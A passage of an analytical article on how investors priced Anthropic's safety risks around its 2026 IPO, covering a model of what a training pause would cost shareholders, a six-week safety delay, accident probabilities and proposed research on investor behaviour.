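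The brokerage Citizens cited Claude's role in building its successor as a reason to buy the shares, but Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-assisted development as a risk because it could pass hidden flaws to future models. Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to the prospectus. AI-assisted development could both speed up growth and raise the risk of an accident, so an analyst who includes only the faster growth will overvalue the company.

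The full research notes go to paying clients and may discuss safety in more detail. German coverage of the Citizens note lists "Sicherheit", which can mean safety or security, among the firm's reasons but doesn't explain how it affected the price target.

### What a pause would cost shareholders

The effect of a delay on Anthropic's value is easy to estimate roughly. If a pause postpones all future profits by d years and changes nothing else, then

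value after delay = value before delay ÷ 1.0974^d

using Damodaran's cost of capital. Applied to Morningstar's estimate, this gives:

| Length of delay | Loss of value | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $92 |
| Six weeks | 1.1% | $91 |
| 6 months | 4.5% | $88 |
| 12 months | 8.9% | $84 |
| 24 months | 17.0% | $76 |

The loss could be smaller because existing models would keep earning money during the pause. It could be much larger if customers left for a competitor that hadn't paused, because the company would still owe its computing bills. Investors would need to know whether a pause applied to the whole industry, since customers might not leave if rivals had paused too.

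Even the two-year delay leaves the shares worth about three times Morningstar's low estimate of $25. Uncertainty about how fast businesses will adopt AI affects the valuation several times more than the delay does, which helps explain why a sensible analyst might not account for a pause separately.

An accident that destroyed the company would matter more. If the chance of one is 1% each year, and the typical dollar of profit arrives in 15 years, the chance of receiving that dollar is 0.99^15, or 86%. The $92 estimate would fall to $79, about the same loss as from a delay of almost two years. A 3% yearly chance would cut it to $58. The analysts' valuations could change substantially if they believed the prospectus's most serious warnings, but Anthropic gives them no probability to use.

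### A safety delay in the second week of trading

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve safety and security. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The company said no incident had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The delay will continue if its safety work is still not good enough in January (finanzen.ch, *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026)).

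Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but investors had reasons to buy besides approval of the company's caution. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists three: expected news about encryption, speculation that November revenue had beaten forecasts, and Anthropic's addition to MSCI's global share indexes at the end of trading. Index funds had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the delay.

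AI shares were also recovering generally. The Nasdaq Composite was up 1.2% around midday, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). If Anthropic normally moves one and a half times as much as that index, the market's rise explains less than two of the 15.9 percentage points. But cybersecurity companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which had not announced a delay, rose by more than 10% on the same day (*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026)), so something was lifting related shares too.

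The estimate above puts the direct cost of a six-week delay at about 1%. A loss that small would be too small to detect in a share that had fallen nearly 9% on its second day and rose 8% on 3 December. The price rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the announcement as a disaster, but it would be consistent with a small penalty, no reaction or a reward.

Amodei's announcement also came with a proposal for a law that could require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Investors may have cared more about the proposed law than about Anthropic's own delay, since the law would slow its competitors too. A better test would be a delay that Anthropic announces on a day without other major news, such as a policy proposal or an index change.

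### Why investors bought

Investors may have ignored the warnings, judged that the likely gains outweighed the risks, or valued Anthropic's reputation for safety. Different buyers probably had different reasons. Index funds have little choice, because they buy shares to match an index. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and JPMorgan estimates that funds may have to buy about $12.7 billion of shares as a result (MarketBeat's *Yorkville Ives Initiates Coverage on Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT)*).

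Retail investors are the most likely to have ignored the details. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for them, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), and few people read 93 pages of risk factors before buying a share. But most had probably heard the main warning, which newspapers and television had covered for weeks. Professional investors studied the document. Morningstar found them worried about governance, computing bills and profitability "among a litany of other risks", and advised them to concentrate on adoption, better models and how much of the value Anthropic can keep.

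That advice fits the view that investors knew about the dangers and thought the gains were worth the risk. Suppose a buyer thinks the shares have a 10% chance of becoming worthless and a 90% chance of being worth $110. Their expected value is $99, so buying at $83 is sensible even for someone who takes the danger seriously.

Some evidence suggests that safety attracted buyers. Morningstar counts safety training as an asset, and Anthropic courts business customers by stressing caution. In the draft prospectus, the company said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. But customers may be paying for a model that makes fewer mistakes and keeps their data private, which is only loosely related to whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose after the company dropped its pledge to pause, which suggests that a reputation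 for safety can also outlast the practices that earned it.

Cathie Wood, who runs the fund manager ARK, thinks Anthropic gains a commercial advantage from keeping its most advanced models private because competitors have fewer chances to learn from them. An investor who agrees might welcome a decision to withhold a dangerous model even if they don't care about the danger.

On the available evidence, professional buyers most likely decided that other considerations outweighed the safety warnings, but few calculated by how much. The published valuations cover revenue and computing costs in detail but contain little about accidents or pauses. We would expect the same if investors had read the warnings and then disregarded them, so the valuations alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

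Researchers could test these explanations by giving professional investors the same financial information about a developer, randomly adding either general warnings or specific evidence about its safeguards, and asking for binding bids. Investors who ignore safety would bid the same in every group, while those who weigh it would bid less when the evidence was bad and more when it was good, by amounts that match the expected losses. Investors who value only the developer's reputation would bid more when they saw its name, even if the evidence about its safeguards was poor.

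Large investors usually tell the banks running a share sale how many shares they would buy at different prices. The banks that ran Anthropic's sale have records of these orders, which would show who demanded a discount, though not why. Analysts could publish their estimates for delays of 6, 12 and 24 months. OpenAI may list in 2027, which would let researchers compare how the two companies' shares react to similar incidents. If investors had been paying extra for Anthropic's reputation, its shares should fall further after a failure of its safeguards than OpenAI's do after a similar failure.
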